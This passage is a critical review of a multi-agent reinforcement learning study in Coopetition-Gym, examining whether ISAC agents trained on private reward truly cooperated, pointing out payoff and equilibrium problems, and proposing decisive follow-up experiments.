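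Weighted reward removes even this mild dilemma. If each agent gives every partner's payoff a weight of at least 4%, full effort maximises its reward whatever the others do. The weights in the experiment were almost certainly higher than this. In that case, high effort would be ordinary reward maximisation, and the reported effort of 35% to 45% would mean the agents had failed to find the best action.

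Other features of the environments favour cooperation. Coopetition-Gym's *TeamProduction-v0* page describes a light penalty for agents that contribute less than 20% of their limit. In the trust environments, contributing builds trust, which affects later payoffs. Coopetition-Gym's *Environment Reference* lists equilibria for many of the environments, but most are stage-game equilibria, which leave out the future value of trust. For example, it gives an equilibrium contribution of about 35 out of 100 for the continuous prisoner's dilemma with trust, but a selfish agent that considered the whole episode might contribute more.

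Coopetition-Gym's *LoyaltyTeam-v0* page describes an environment that gives loyal agents a bonus that grows with their teammates' welfare. The published formula defines an agent's loyalty as its recent average contribution as a share of the limit. A fully loyal agent receives a bonus of 80% of its teammates' average payoff and gets back 30% of its own effort costs. With the four-agent constants, full effort becomes the selfish choice once loyalty exceeds about 11%.

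Pant and Yu say that private reward excludes this bonus from the learning signal. Anyone who reruns the experiment should check this in the code, because an agent that received the bonus would be learning from its teammates' payoffs even if its reward were labelled private.

### Scripted defectors and trained agents

Pant and Yu also tested whether an agent could exploit its partners by defecting at the right moment. All the agents contributed half of their limit, and then one stopped contributing at a chosen point between 50% and 99% of the way through the episode. They counted this as exploitation if the defector gained and its partners lost, and found none in 504 tests. An agent that gradually reduced its effort over the last fifth of the episode did exploit its partners in six of the 20 environments, but it gained at most 0.41%.

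Pant and Yu conclude that ISAC's advantage over constant actions does not come from exploiting partners through well-timed defection. But every agent in these tests followed a script, so the results are evidence about the environments' payoffs, not about whether ISAC agents exploit one another or punish a partner that defects. In a related test with fixed levels of cooperation, they note that the results were identical for every algorithm because the trained policies were not used.

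The failure of sudden defection in the four-agent environment also follows from the published payoffs. When everyone contributes 25, each agent earns 132 per step. If one agent stops contributing, it earns 128, because it loses more from the lower output than it gains by saving effort. The starting contribution of 25 was already below the equilibrium effort of 34, so a selfish agent had no reason to contribute less.

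Average effort can also hide exploitation. Because the equilibrium in this environment fixes only the total contribution, the agents could reach it with two contributing 50, one contributing 37 and one contributing nothing. The free-rider would earn about 196 per step and the two largest contributors about 146 each. An average effort of 40% could come from four agents that each contribute 20, or from two that make all the contributions. The published results do not give each agent's effort and payoff, so we cannot tell which happened.

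Pant and Yu do not report what happens when a trained agent faces a partner that defects, or how much the trained agent could gain by switching to a best response. ISAC's training encourages exploration, which makes it less likely that the agents overlooked an obviously better action, but they still need to be tested.

### Verdict on each test

| Test | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agents cooperate above the Nash level? | Not established | The printed equilibrium is wrong, and the recorded returns do not match the published payoffs |
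| Was the result consistent across runs? | Partly | ISAC beat the best constant action in every run, but there is no count of cooperative runs under private reward |
| Did the agents learn without a shared signal? | Failed | The main evidence comes from weighted reward |
| Did the agents face a dilemma? | Not established | Small partner weights, trust or loyalty can make cooperation the selfish choice |
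| Do high payoffs reflect cooperation? | Not established | There are no separate payoffs for each agent, and the measure of partner influence can rise without any change in behaviour |
| Had the agents overlooked a better strategy? | Not tested | The defection tests used scripted actions |

The evidence therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that the agents trained on private reward cooperated implicitly.

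### Runs that would decide the claim

The easiest next step is to reanalyze existing data, which requires no new training. Pant and Yu have released a dataset that includes their private-reward runs. If it contains each agent's actions, researchers could calculate each agent's own payoff and compare it with a corrected equilibrium. They should start with ISAC and the other independent learners, and report each run separately.

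New runs should use an environment with a stronger dilemma, which could be made by raising the cost of effort in the four-agent environment from 1 to 2. Equilibrium effort would fall to 3.4 per agent, close to the value that Pant and Yu intended, and each agent would earn 32 per step, compared with 155 if all four gave full effort. An agent that contributed nothing while the others gave full effort would earn 208.5, so free-riding would be much more tempting than it is now.

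The experiment would then have four parts:

1. Train at least 30 groups under private reward, with a separate network for each agent and no trust effects, loyalty bonuses, penalties or team bonuses. Agents should still see one another's previous effort, so that they can learn to punish free-riding, but they should not know when the episode will end. Random play would score about 0.6 on the cooperation index, so a group should count as cooperative only if it scores well above that, for example above 0.8.
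2. Train other groups in the same way under weighted and common reward, and score all of them on the original payoffs.
3. Train single agents with partners whose effort never changes. These agents should learn to free-ride when their partners contribute a lot.
4. Freeze the cooperative groups from the first part. Force one agent to stop contributing for a few steps and record how the others respond, then train several replacements for that agent against its frozen partners.

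If many of the private-reward groups cooperated and punished the forced defection, and the replacements could not earn more, Pant and Yu would have strong evidence of implicit cooperation. If the private-reward groups settled near an effort of 3.4 while the weighted-reward groups contributed much more, the partner payoffs would better explain the cooperation.
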